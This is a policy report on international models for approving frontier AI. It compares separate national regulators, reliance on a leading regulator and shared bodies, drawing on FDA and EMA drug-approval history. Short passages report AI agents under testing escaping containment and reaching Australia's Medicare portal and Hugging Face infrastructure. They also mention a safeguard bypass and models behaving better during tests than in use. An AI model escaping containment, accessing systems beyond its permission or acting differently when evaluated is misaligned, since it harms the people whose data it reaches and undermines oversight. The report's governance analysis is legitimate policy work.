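# International models for approving frontier AI: national regulators, reliance on a leading regulator, and shared regulators

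## What it means to approve a frontier AI model, and why many countries have a stake

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most companies that build these models are American or Chinese, but people nearly everywhere use the models. In 2026 a group of governments called for mandatory testing before release, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, asked for a stricter requirement, a permit like the one a new medicine needs. A permit is valid only where the regulator that issued it has authority. If governments start to require permits, someone will have to decide whether a US permit counts in Australia or Kenya, and who examines the evidence for countries that have no one trained to do it.

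A model that counts as "frontier" today will probably be ordinary in two years, so a law has to tie the word to something officials can measure, often the amount of computing power used in training. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, classes both "frontier AI" and such compute thresholds as proxies, terms that stand in for what lawmakers actually worry about. Proxies can become outdated, as one of the article's cases shows. The US Congress wrote a 1992 law on home recording around digital tape and left out recordings stored on computer hard drives, and a court later found that the law did not cover an early MP3 player. An approval law could similarly miss a dangerous model if developers learned to get more capability out of less training. Countries may also set different thresholds, in which case the same model would need a permit in one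 country but not in another.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, which lets them cut off a customer or withdraw the model later. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody can recall them, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes. A regulator can suspend a permit to sell access, but suspending a permit to publish weights achieves very little once the file is out. Publication also makes the model available in every country at once, even if other governments object.

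An evaluation is a test, under stated conditions, of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The conditions matter because a model may be fairly harmless when it only writes text in a chat window, but much less so as an agent, with tools, passwords and a network connection, carrying out tasks on its own. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, argues in an article on Hinton's ideas that a useful test has to establish which version the testers examined and under what conditions. According to Biometric Update's summary of his November 2026 paper, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University wants ratings to cover the model as its developer will deploy it, and wants evaluators to revisit them after updates or safeguard failures.

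Approval means that nobody may release or use a product until a regulator has reviewed test evidence and given permission. China comes closest to requiring it. Since 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required public-facing services to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before launch, which in practice amounts to a permit. But the permit is for offering a service to the public in China, whether or not the service uses a frontier model, and developers don't need one to build a model or use it in-house. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a permit to release a model. The United States has a voluntary federal process, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents. As of December 2026, no country or international body has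 a full approval system designed for frontier models and covering both their release and their use. Fusco thinks a licensing regime would be the wrong tool, because broad requirements before release could burden small developers and delay legitimate security research. He proposes a narrower duty for developers of models with serious cyber capability, who would notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risk, and give different users different levels of access.

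### Four functions that can sit at different levels

Regulating a model involves four tasks. The first is setting standards, which specify what dangers to test for, how to test for them, and what results are too bad to accept. The second is assessing the evidence about a particular model. The third is deciding, based on that assessment, whether to allow its release. The fourth is enforcing the decision, with inspections, fines or an order to switch the model off. A single agency can do all four, or several bodies can divide them. For example, an international body might write a test that one country's laboratory runs, and thirty governments might then use the results to make their own decisions.

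Proposals from 2026 already treat setting standards and verifying compliance as separate tasks. When Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a United Nations convention on AI safeguards in September, he pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, for technical standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, for verification. Biometric Update notes that standards can do little on their own. Engineers can agree on how an AI agent proves its identity and what records it must leave, but a government has to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalty is.

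The distinction between assessing a model and deciding whether to approve it matters most in determining whose approval counts where. Assessment is technical. Two competent teams that run the same test on the same version of a model should get similar results, so one country can in principle use another's work. A decision also requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit, so two governments can read the same report and reasonably reach different decisions. For example, a country whose hospitals run on old software has more to fear from a model that is good at hacking than a country whose hospitals are well defended. Enforcement is the hardest to share across borders, because it requires legal power over a company, a building or a sale.

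### Where a state has a hold on a model

A state can reach a model through its developer, through the computers it runs on, or through the market in which people use it.

The home country, whose law governs the developer, has the most control. It can demand documents, send in inspectors and stop work on a model before anyone outside the company has seen it. Its decisions can also affect access in every other country. In June 2026, a US government directive required the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

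A country with large data centres within its borders has a different kind of leverage. It can require their operators to record who is training which models, admit inspectors, or cut off a customer. These powers also reach foreign developers who rent computing power there. But few countries have the enormous clusters of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model, and a developer who dislikes the terms can often train elsewhere. A country that only hosts the machines that answer its own citizens' queries has less leverage, because a company can answer them from abroad.

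Any government can still restrict access to its own market by forbidding a sale, fining a company's local branch or telling its ministries not to buy. Its leverage depends on the size of that market. A developer may redo its safety tests to keep a few hundred million customers but skip a country of five million. Refusing a model also deprives the country's own firms and hospitals of the tool. And it doesn't prevent the model from being used across the border, or stop residents from downloading published weights, which they can do in an afternoon.

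Most countries have only this last hold, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators from many parties and countries, argues in a declaration that responsibility cannot rest only with the countries that build frontier models, since others are putting AI into public services and critical infrastructure with no say over how companies build or release it. By late November 2026, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed the declaration.

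An incident in Australia shows how an AI system developed in one country can affect another. In September 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an agent belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A later government review found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data. Biometric Update places the case among several from 2026 that happened while companies were testing systems they had not yet released to customers; in July, OpenAI agents under evaluation had also escaped containment and accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. No Australian authority had approved the agent involved in the Medicare incident, because Australia had no process for doing so.

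Approval required only at the point of sale would have come too late in this case. Even if Australia had run a strict licensing system for AI products, the agent was still in a company's test environment, and the regulator would have had no application to review. Only a government with power over OpenAI, or over the machines it was using, could have imposed conditions on the test. For countries in Australia's position, much therefore depends on whether approval covers only public release or also what developers do before it, and on whether the governments that can regulate that earlier work will do so on behalf of people abroad.

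### Four reasons for acting internationally

International cooperation is slow and expensive, and much of AI policy doesn't need it. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) try to identify which issues do need it by examining nine policy areas against four factors that give states a reason to act together. This report uses the same four factors to compare ways of organising approval.

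The first issue is cross-border harm. The paper uses the economists' term "cross-border externalities" for costs that fall outside the country whose choices produced them. The Medicare portal is a small example. A home regulator that counts only harm to its own residents will approve some models that leave the world as a whole worse off, even if it does its job perfectly by its own standards.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving a business to wherever the rules are lightest. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) lists a possible "race to the bottom", in which governments loosen their rules to attract or keep companies, as one reason AI governance has to be international. Moving an entire laboratory is hard, but renting computers in a country with lighter rules, or serving customers from one, is much easier. An approval arrangement has to remain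 effective when companies do either.

Countries also differ in their capacity to examine frontier models. The work requires specialists whom developers are also trying to hire, and access to the model that a small country has little power to demand. Poorer countries do attend the meetings where standards are written. At the June 2026 meeting of the ITU study group on security, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank, according to Biometric Update. Attending is worthwhile, but it does not give a health ministry anyone who can judge whether a developer's test results are sound.

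Finally, interoperability means that work done under one country's rules can be used under another's. Countries built digital identity documents to different standards, and those documents still work poorly across borders. Similarly, if every regulator asks for its own tests in its own format, developers repeat the same work many times and nobody can compare the results. A treaty would not automatically solve this. Biometric Update lists whether one jurisdiction would recognise another's evaluation among the questions a UN convention would leave open.

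Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international governance in five of their nine areas: model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of companies that supply computing power, and content provenance (ways of showing where a piece of media came from). The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The nine areas don't include the decision to let a model onto the market, so the findings support common standards and shared assessment but don't settle who should approve a model.

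All four factors favour acting together, so they leave out what a country gives up by doing so, above all the freedom to refuse a model that its partners accept. The factors can also conflict. If forty countries all accepted the decisions of one lax regulator, interoperability would be excellent and gaps in capacity would hardly matter, but cross-border harm might well get worse.

### Hinton's proposal

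Hinton made his case for drug-style approval twice in the autumn of 2026. In October he told the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that a company has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. He said this takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and called it the very least one should ask of AI. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* describes his proposed gatekeeper as a federal regulator and contrasts this with current practice, in which companies judge for themselves whether their products pass internal safety benchmarks.

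He returned to the idea in an interview that the Guardian published on 3 November, saying that companies should have to give "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. He gave the example of thalidomide, the 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. He thought it had been wrong to release the drug and leave people to sue afterwards, and he accused the big technology companies of asking for the same treatment for AI.

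It is uncertain whether he wants that authority to be international, though some coverage suggests he does. Libnanews, drawing on Lebanese press reports, says he proposed an international authority modelled on drug control. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* presents the same interview as a call for a federal agency, but quotes him specifying only that the authority be independent. He has clearly backed other kinds of international action. Clubic's *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*, a French account of the interview, reports that he supports a plan, endorsed by Finland and 32 other countries, for mandatory tests of frontier models by independent evaluators using common standards. This appears to be the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched in September with the signatures of 22 leaders. On 13 October, he and Yoshua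 Bengio, another pioneer of the field, joined about 400 scientists in an open letter, described in Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. The letter asks for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models that can hack, and would record containment failures. The body would not license models, but its remit would address what went wrong in Australia more directly than a sales permit would.

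The test Hinton named in November, whether a model does more good than harm, would also be harder for an international authority to apply than a pure safety test. Governments might agree on whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but to agree on whether its benefits outweigh its dangers, they would have to weigh jobs, growth, security and much else against each other, and the balance differs from country to country.

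Governments that did want approval would have four main ways of arranging it among themselves, all of which medicines regulators have tried:

- Each country can set its own requirements, review the evidence itself and take its own decision.
- Countries can lean on a leading regulator, most likely the American one in the case of AI, either giving weight to its assessment while still deciding for themselves (reliance) or accepting its decision as sufficient (recognition).
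- Several regulators can divide or share one assessment in a joint review, after which each decides separately.
- A group of countries can create a shared regulator, whose assessment leads to one decision that binds them all.

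## How far drug approval is a guide to approving AI models

Hinton holds up drug approval as a model for AI. Under that system, a drug's maker has to convince the FDA that the drug is safe and works, and pays for the evidence. If the evidence falls short, the FDA can refuse approval without having to prove that the drug does harm.

The company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before the company can give it to people, the FDA has to accept the early results and an ethics board has to review the research plan. Human trials usually run in three phases. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of the FDA as a model for AI, Phase 1 involves fewer than 100 people, lasts several months and is used to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves several hundred patients, lasts up to two years, and tests whether the drug works and what side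 effects it has. Phase 3 can involve 3,000 volunteers and last four years. The company and the FDA agree beforehand on the endpoints, meaning the results that will count as success, so the company can't choose a flattering measure after seeing the data.

The company then submits the whole record. FDA staff review the data, sometimes inspect the sites, and may consult a committee of outside experts before they approve the drug or ask for more evidence. The agency has agreed time goals with the industry, whose fees pay for much of the work. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications (for drugs that promise a significant improvement in treatment) within six. Those periods begin after a 60-day filing period, so the goals are about twelve and eight months from submission. Europe's shared procedure also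 takes months.

After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and searches health records for patterns. It can demand further studies or a new warning label, and it can take a drug off the market. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that these powers are weaker than the power to refuse approval. A company has less reason to cooperate once its drug has been approved.

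### What the drug system takes for granted

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what conditions approval regulation needs in order to work, and whether frontier AI meets them. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. He and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a further step, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Both the tests and the veto are essential. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made some developers report test results to the government, didn't qualify because it gave nobody the power to refuse permission.

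Approval requires a clearly defined product. A drug is the same molecule in every pill, so a regulator can use results from thousands of patients to learn something about how the next one will respond. An AI model is much less stable, because developers and their customers can change its behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or by building it into software that lets it use tools. Either change can make the model more dangerous than the version the regulator tested, so the law has to specify which changes create a new product. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the argument, Carpenter (2024) describes how too broad a definition can overwhelm reviewers with applications, so that they miss real dangers, while too narrow a definition can let dangerous models escape review.

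Deciding who should apply can be equally hard. Drug regulators deal with a "sponsor", the company that files the application, even if someone else discovered the molecule. With AI, the company that builds a model into a product often isn't the one that trained it, and may lack the information to test it properly. A law could name a sponsor for every model, but the sponsor could hardly take responsibility for a model after strangers had retrained it.

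Drug approval also depends on being able to estimate harm through experiments. Doctors have long known that many drugs strain the liver, for example. They can measure the damage, and a large enough trial shows roughly how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can do the same for the worst risks of frontier AI, and they think this may be the most important of the mismatches they discuss. Some harms can be described but not given a probability, and others nobody has thought of yet. They compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, with the stress tests that regulators run on financial institutions. Such tests existed before the 2008 financial crisis, but they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

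Some AI dangers resemble the risks of drugs more than others do. A laboratory can run a model against the same simulated network a thousand times and count the break-ins, which gives it something like a failure rate. It can't estimate in the same way how many criminals will attempt break-ins, or how well hospitals will be defended by then. So a regulator may get good evidence about what a model can do but much poorer evidence about how much harm will follow.

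A drug's side effects fall mostly on the patient, who also gets the benefit, so reviewers can weigh the two within the same group of people. Carpenter and Ezell briefly discuss how AI differs. They describe its risk as "highly diffusive and contagious", and argue that common rules across countries would matter far more for AI than for medicines. AI Now notes that the buyer of an AI system is often not the person it affects. For example, an employer buys software to screen job applicants, and the applicants are harmed by its mistakes. Medicines regulators have some experience with risks that spread, because certain biological products can transmit infections, but specialists usually know which warning signs to look for in those cases.

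Lastly, the regulator has to be able to find out what companies are doing. It is difficult to run a secret drug trial, since the compound has to be registered with the FDA and hospitals, ethics boards and statisticians all take part. Selling an unapproved drug on a large scale is difficult too, partly because insurers won't pay for it. By contrast, an AI developer can do most of its testing in its own offices and may never write some of it down. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell mention that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even drug companies neglect tests once the regulator can no longer withhold approval. They had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. An AI regulator's best source of information is probably data centre operators, who can notice large training jobs, unless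 training gets cheaper or moves abroad.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but they don't think this is permanent. The US drug law of 1906 let the government remove products from the market but not block new ones. It gained that power in 1938, after an untested solvent in a liquid medicine had killed more than a hundred people. Companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. The science of drug testing developed alongside the law, and AI regulation could develop in the same way, starting with registration and incident reports. However, Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the first AI disaster might be too severe to learn from.

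### The case for borrowing from the FDA

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who interviewed 20 experts for their Ada Lovelace Institute study, see the same uncertainty as a reason to start. They draw mainly on how the FDA treats its highest-risk medical devices and software. Their interviewees and sources suggest that foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products) are at least as complex as those devices, newer, and possibly as dangerous. The FDA also didn't know at first exactly what to require of a new kind of product. It tends to begin with a broad requirement, such as that the product must not hurt people, and makes it more precise as companies submit evidence and reviewers learn from each application.

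One proposal for AI would put an approval gate just before a model becomes widely available. Developers would have notified the regulator of large training runs well before that, and independent auditors would have tested the model. At first the regulator would ask mainly for disclosure and exploratory evidence, and it would set firmer thresholds once it had reliable tests. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can measure the risks yet. But until the thresholds exist, the regulator decides largely on judgement and developers can't be sure what would satisfy it.

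The study also identifies problems with applying the FDA's approach to AI. Only large companies can easily afford FDA-style compliance, so approval could entrench the leading developers. The FDA is better at judging a product in a defined use than at spotting harms that spread through a whole society. It also relies on industry for expertise in new fields, and an AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more. An approval requirement works best when it applies after a risk has become visible but before it has spread. That point is fairly clear for drugs, but a foundation model's risks can arise in the training data, during training or in a customer's product.

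AI Now's report came out of a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others. It takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, and calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. Its experts think approval works best for a particular application, where someone can state the product's purpose and check whether the product achieves it. Testing a general-purpose model for every possible harm may be intractable, and for such models they suggest borrowing from financial regulation. They are more enthusiastic about how much knowledge the FDA has produced. Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who advised the project, argues that nobody understood much about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out.

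The AI Now Institute also regrets that AI policy focuses so much on safety and so little on whether the products work. The FDA weighs both, which is close to Hinton's test of whether a model does more good than harm. But a drug is meant to have a specific benefit, such as lower blood pressure, and nobody can list the benefits of a model that millions of people use for different things.

The two institutes' disagreement about where to require approval matters for international policy. Almost any government can approve applications, because the hospital or bank that uses them is on its territory. But a hacker can use a model without an approved application, and the dangers that prompted calls for approval in 2026 mostly come from what the underlying model can do. Controlling what a model can do usually requires power over its developer, which few governments have.

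Some critics reject approval in any form. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an opinion essay, argues that AI tools produce speech, and that making their developers ask for permission looks like "prior restraint", a government veto over speech before anyone has heard it. It proposes voluntary testing, common standards and a quick response to concrete threats instead. The constitutional objection is specifically American, but if US courts accepted it, other countries would have no American approval to rely on.

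### Harm before release, constant updates and published weights

The agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was still in testing, so a permit to sell would have come too late. Drug law also requires a company to get permission before it first gives a compound to people, years before it sells anything. The equivalent for AI might be permission to connect an unreleased model to the internet or to let staff use it on real systems. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, for some later modifications, or for operating the data centres where companies train and store regulated models. They note that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without harming anyone, but somebody can steal an unreleased model and use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute study proposes mandatory notification at the training stage. A government would then know that a model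 existed, but notification alone wouldn't have kept the agent out of the portal.

Even the earlier gate is an imperfect match. Researchers know who the volunteers in a drug trial are, and the volunteers have agreed to take part, whereas an AI model under internal testing could reach the records of people on the other side of the world who have agreed to nothing. A regulator overseeing internal tests would therefore have to examine containment closely, much as inspectors do at a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

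A developer may update an AI model every few weeks, which is too often for a full review each time. The FDA already faces this problem with medical software, and lets companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. Changes that fit the plan need no new approval, but a new use does. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* goes further and puts repeated checks after release at the centre of oversight. It adds that large language models, the type behind today's chatbots, need special methods of evaluation. A change plan depends on how well the company can predict the effects of a change. An update meant to improve a model's programming ability may also make it better at breaking into computers, and the developer may only discover this afterwards.

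Small changes can also add up. Some medical devices get through the FDA faster because their manufacturers show that they resemble a device already on sale. Over several generations, some of these devices have drifted far from the use that the FDA originally approved, a problem known as "predicate creep". An AI model updated monthly could drift as far in a year, even if each version closely resembled the one before. It would be safer to compare each update with the last fully reviewed version, and to require a new review once the difference passed a set limit.

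The FDA can approve a drug on imperfect evidence partly because it can later withdraw the approval. A regulator can't recall a model once its weights are published, so the decision before release has to cover everything that may happen later, including versions that others have retrained to remove the safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute study proposes requiring hosting platforms to take down harmful models, which would slow new downloads but not remove existing copies. It seems reasonable to require much stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it sells access.

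An AI approval law would also need a different trigger from drug law. AI Now points out that the FDA's control over drugs depends on marketing, and Carpenter observes that many language models circulate widely before anyone tries to make money from them. A law that applied only to sales might not cover a model offered as a free download.

### A year's review and a seven-week lead

The research organisation Epoch AI found that from February 2024 to June 2026, a new model displaced the leading one after a median of about seven weeks. A standard FDA review takes about a year from submission. If an AI regulator took as long, and releases elsewhere continued at the same pace, a model that was the world's best when its developer applied could have had roughly seven successors by the time it got its permit. Even with an eight-month priority review, it could have had about five.

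Drug trials take years, and they account for most of the cost of drug regulation, more than the final decision does. AI testers can do some things faster, because they can run many copies of a model at once and don't have to wait months to see whether a drug damages a patient's liver. But some harms appear only after a large number of people have used a model for a while, and testers can't speed that up.

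Many businesses will keep using a model after it stops being the best available. If all developers had to wait equally long for approval, their models would come out in nearly the same order, and users would get them all later. A delay is much harder to sustain when only some countries impose it. A developer with a slow home regulator could lose its lead to a competitor that has no regulator, and would press its government to speed up approval or drop the requirement.

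A regulator would probably have to start reviewing a frontier model while the developer was still building it. The FDA already does some of this for drugs, advising on trial designs and seeing results at roughly the same time as the company. The Ada Lovelace Institute study discusses a similar proposal for AI, in which developers would report to the regulator before training, during training and again before release. If the regulator had followed the model from the beginning, the final decision could take only weeks.

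### What carries over between countries

Hinton cited thalidomide as an argument for approval before sale, but the case is also relevant to whose approval a country should trust. The FDA refused the drug after other countries had approved it. American pharmacies would have sold it if the United States had recognised those approvals, and the other countries would have avoided a disaster if they had waited for the FDA's decision and followed it. A country can therefore catch another regulator's mistake by doing its own assessment, or avoid making one by relying on a better regulator. The choice should depend on how good its own reviewers are compared with those elsewhere.

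Carpenter and Ezell's conditions for approval are also useful for judging a foreign regulator. Before relying on one, a government would want to know whether it learns about models during development, whether it sees the test data or only the developer's summary, and whether it has ever been able to refuse approval. A body that tests models only when developers volunteer them might do excellent technical work and still neither see the developer's test data nor be able to refuse approval.

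A country that relies on another's approval also needs to see the reasoning behind it. Since 2007, US law has required the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs, which other regulators can then check. AI assessments would be harder to publish in full, because they could contain trade secrets or instructions for getting round a safeguard, so regulators would need a way to share them in confidence. They would also have to confirm that the model released in their country was the one that had been tested. An approved pill is chemically the same in the United States and Kenya, but a model may reach Kenya with a later update or weaker safeguards than the version tested in the United States.

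Differences between regulators don't always lower standards. European countries used to demand less evidence from drug companies than the United States did, but they gradually moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider them stricter than the United States. Carpenter and Ezell want common minimum rules for AI, but they worry that complete uniformity would stop countries from learning from each other's experiments.

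Few countries could build anything like the FDA, which had around 18,000 employees in 2022, even if they needed only a small part of it for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute study mentions mutual recognition, backed by limits on trade, as a way to extend national approval systems across borders. Countries that share the work need to do it in parallel. If one regulator waits for another's finished report before starting its own review, the two review times add up, and the developer may already be seeking approval for its next model by the time both are done.

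## Separate national regulators: each country decides for itself

When every country reviews products and decides for itself, an approval in one has no legal effect in the others. This is the default when governments have no other agreement. Separate regulators can still talk to each other. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews drugs for the whole European Union, exchange information and run joint working groups, but neither has to accept the other's conclusions.

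The simplest argument for separate regulators is accountability to voters. If a government approves an AI model that criminals then use to shut down hospitals, its citizens can vote it out. They can't do that if a foreign regulator made the decision, because that regulator answers to its own public and may not have considered them at all.

Countries also differ in how much risk they will accept, often for good reasons. A country with very few doctors may want a model that gives decent medical advice, even if it makes mistakes that a richer country wouldn't tolerate. Safety evidence can also depend on local conditions, since safeguards tested in English may not work as well in Swahili.

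When several regulators review the same product separately, one may also notice a problem that the others missed. Thalidomide is the classic example.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in the 1950s as an over-the-counter sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to the history *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA for permission to sell it in the United States.

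The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the agency a month earlier. The law gave her 60 days to review it. If she told the company the application was incomplete, the company had to resubmit it with more data, and the 60 days began again. The company kept sending what it considered proof of safety and pressing her to approve the drug, but Kelsey still found the evidence inadequate, as the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with hands and feet growing directly from their shoulders and hips.

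Thalidomide had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide by the time companies withdrew it in 1961 and 1962, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), an article from the Washington broadcaster WETA, reports more than 2,500 cases in Germany and 17 in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples before it had approval.

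Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because the company hadn't shown that it was safe, not because she foresaw the birth defects. A second reviewer can therefore prevent a disaster without identifying the particular danger. But the case makes separate regulation look slightly better than it should. Some countries that sold the drug, including Britain, had no regulator that reviewed a drug's safety before sale, so the comparison is partly between having a review and having none. Kelsey's decision also protected only people in the United States, and women elsewhere went on taking the drug for another year.

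### How often the FDA and the EMA disagree

Judging how often a second review changes the outcome requires more than one famous case. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) examined 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 on which both agencies reached a decision. The agencies agreed 91% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination, according to a summary by Grégoire Paquet. Only two drugs still had different outcomes, both approved in Europe but not in the United States: corifollitropin alfa, a fertility treatment, and ataluren, for a muscle-wasting disease.

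In most of the early disagreements, the FDA turned down a drug that the EMA approved, then later approved it too. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports eight such cases. It also reports one case of the reverse, in which the EMA first refused a treatment for multiple myeloma and later approved it.

The agencies disagreed most often because they drew different conclusions about whether a drug worked. The second most common reason was that they had received different evidence, as the EMA explains. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA could see additional trials or longer follow-up of the same patients. Some disagreements therefore came from the timing of applications rather than from differences in judgement. When the FDA approved a drug at the second attempt, it had usually just received data that the EMA already had during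 its first review.

Two agencies can also approve the same drug on different terms. Of 25 cancer drugs, the FDA gave 12 accelerated approval, which lets patients have a drug while the company gathers more evidence. The EMA used its own special forms of approval for seven.

A 98% agreement rate between two regulators doesn't show that the second review is a waste of money. The figure can't show how many mistakes the agencies made together, and companies may prepare better evidence because they know two sets of reviewers will read it. The study is also limited because officials of the two agencies wrote it, it covers a short period, and it leaves out every drug that only one agency ever reviewed. Brennan describes some later disagreements, in which the EMA's committee rejected three drugs in 2018 and 2019 that the FDA had approved. One was glutamine, a sickle cell treatment. The FDA credited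 it with reducing hospital visits, but the EMA's committee didn't think the main trial had shown this.

The dispute over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was much more public. Biogen, its maker, had run two main trials in more than 3,000 patients with early-stage disease, and the results conflicted. The FDA's outside advisers found too little evidence of benefit. The agency overruled them and granted accelerated approval in June 2021, and at least three of the 11 advisers resigned, according to ScienceAlert. An FDA official acknowledged that the data "left residual uncertainties regarding clinical benefit", in a statement quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA required Biogen to run another trial to confirm that the drug helped.

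Six months later the EMA recommended against approval, in its *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021). Alzforum's *European Regulators Turn Down Aduhelm; Price Drops* reports that the agency cited the conflicting trials and swelling and bleeding in the brain, which doctors might not be able to manage adequately in ordinary practice. Biogen asked for a re-examination but withdrew its application before it was complete, according to the EMA's *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2022). In January 2024 Biogen announced it was discontinuing the drug everywhere to put more resources into Leqembi, a newer Alzheimer's treatment.

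Both agencies knew that the trials conflicted, but they disagreed about whether patients should get the drug before anyone had resolved the conflict. That was a judgement about how much risk to accept, which supporters of separate regulation want each country to make for itself. Biogen gave a business reason for withdrawing the drug, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that Europe was right. A first refusal also isn't always final. An EMA committee rejected Leqembi too, in July 2024, but reversed itself after an appeal, according to PharmaVoice.

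Each regulator's decision on aducanumab mainly affected people in its own jurisdiction. Americans could take the drug without exposing Europeans to its side effects.

### Waiting and duplicated work

When countries approve drugs separately, patients in one country often wait for a drug that people elsewhere can already buy, a delay researchers call drug lag. *PP70 Comparison Of Approval Dates Of New Substances* (Batscheider, Shlaen and colleagues, 2025) covers 390 new medicines that the FDA or the EMA approved between January 2018 and November 2023. Both agencies approved 237 of them. The FDA was more than six months ahead for 57% of these, and the EMA for 11%. For the other 32%, the two approvals came within six months of each other.

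Companies often apply later in Europe than in the United States, and European reviews also take longer. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* cites a comparison of 115 new substances that the FDA, the EMA or both approved between 2014 and 2016. The median review took 319 days at the FDA and 409 at the EMA. For breast cancer drugs, *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that European approval lagged by a median of about 12 months. European reviews of these drugs took more than twice as long, even though the two agencies had been making the same or very similar decisions for years.

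An earlier foreign approval doesn't necessarily make the next review faster. *FDA first to global follow-on* tracked cancer drugs that the FDA approved through its faster procedures and that regulators in Europe, Australia or Japan approved later. Of 18 Australian approvals with usable documents, five matched the FDA's decision in every respect the researchers examined. The median review took 394 days for those five and 382 for the rest. The difference means little with so few cases, but there is no sign that agreeing with the FDA saved Australia any time. A regulator that repeats the whole review will probably take about as long whatever it concludes.

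These waits would matter more for AI. With a new leading model about every seven weeks, as described earlier, the lead would change almost twice during the 90-day difference between the FDA and the EMA. Small countries would probably wait longest, since companies often apply second in the European Union even though it has about 450 million people.

Each country also needs its own experts, and most don't have enough. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used public information to assess how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

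Separate reviews create a security risk as well as repeated work for developers. A serious review may require access to a model before its release, perhaps with its safeguards turned off, and each additional regulator with that access is another place from which someone could steal the model.

### Ten regulators and two kinds of mistake

To see how mistakes add up when several countries decide separately, suppose ten regulators review the same models. Each approves 10% of the dangerous models and rejects 10% of the safe ones, and their mistakes are independent of one another. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real error rates.

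If ten national regulators decide independently and each has a 90% chance of correctly rejecting a dangerous model, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance that at least one country approves it. If each regulator also has a 90% chance of correctly approving a safe model, the chance that at least one country rejects it is also about 65%.

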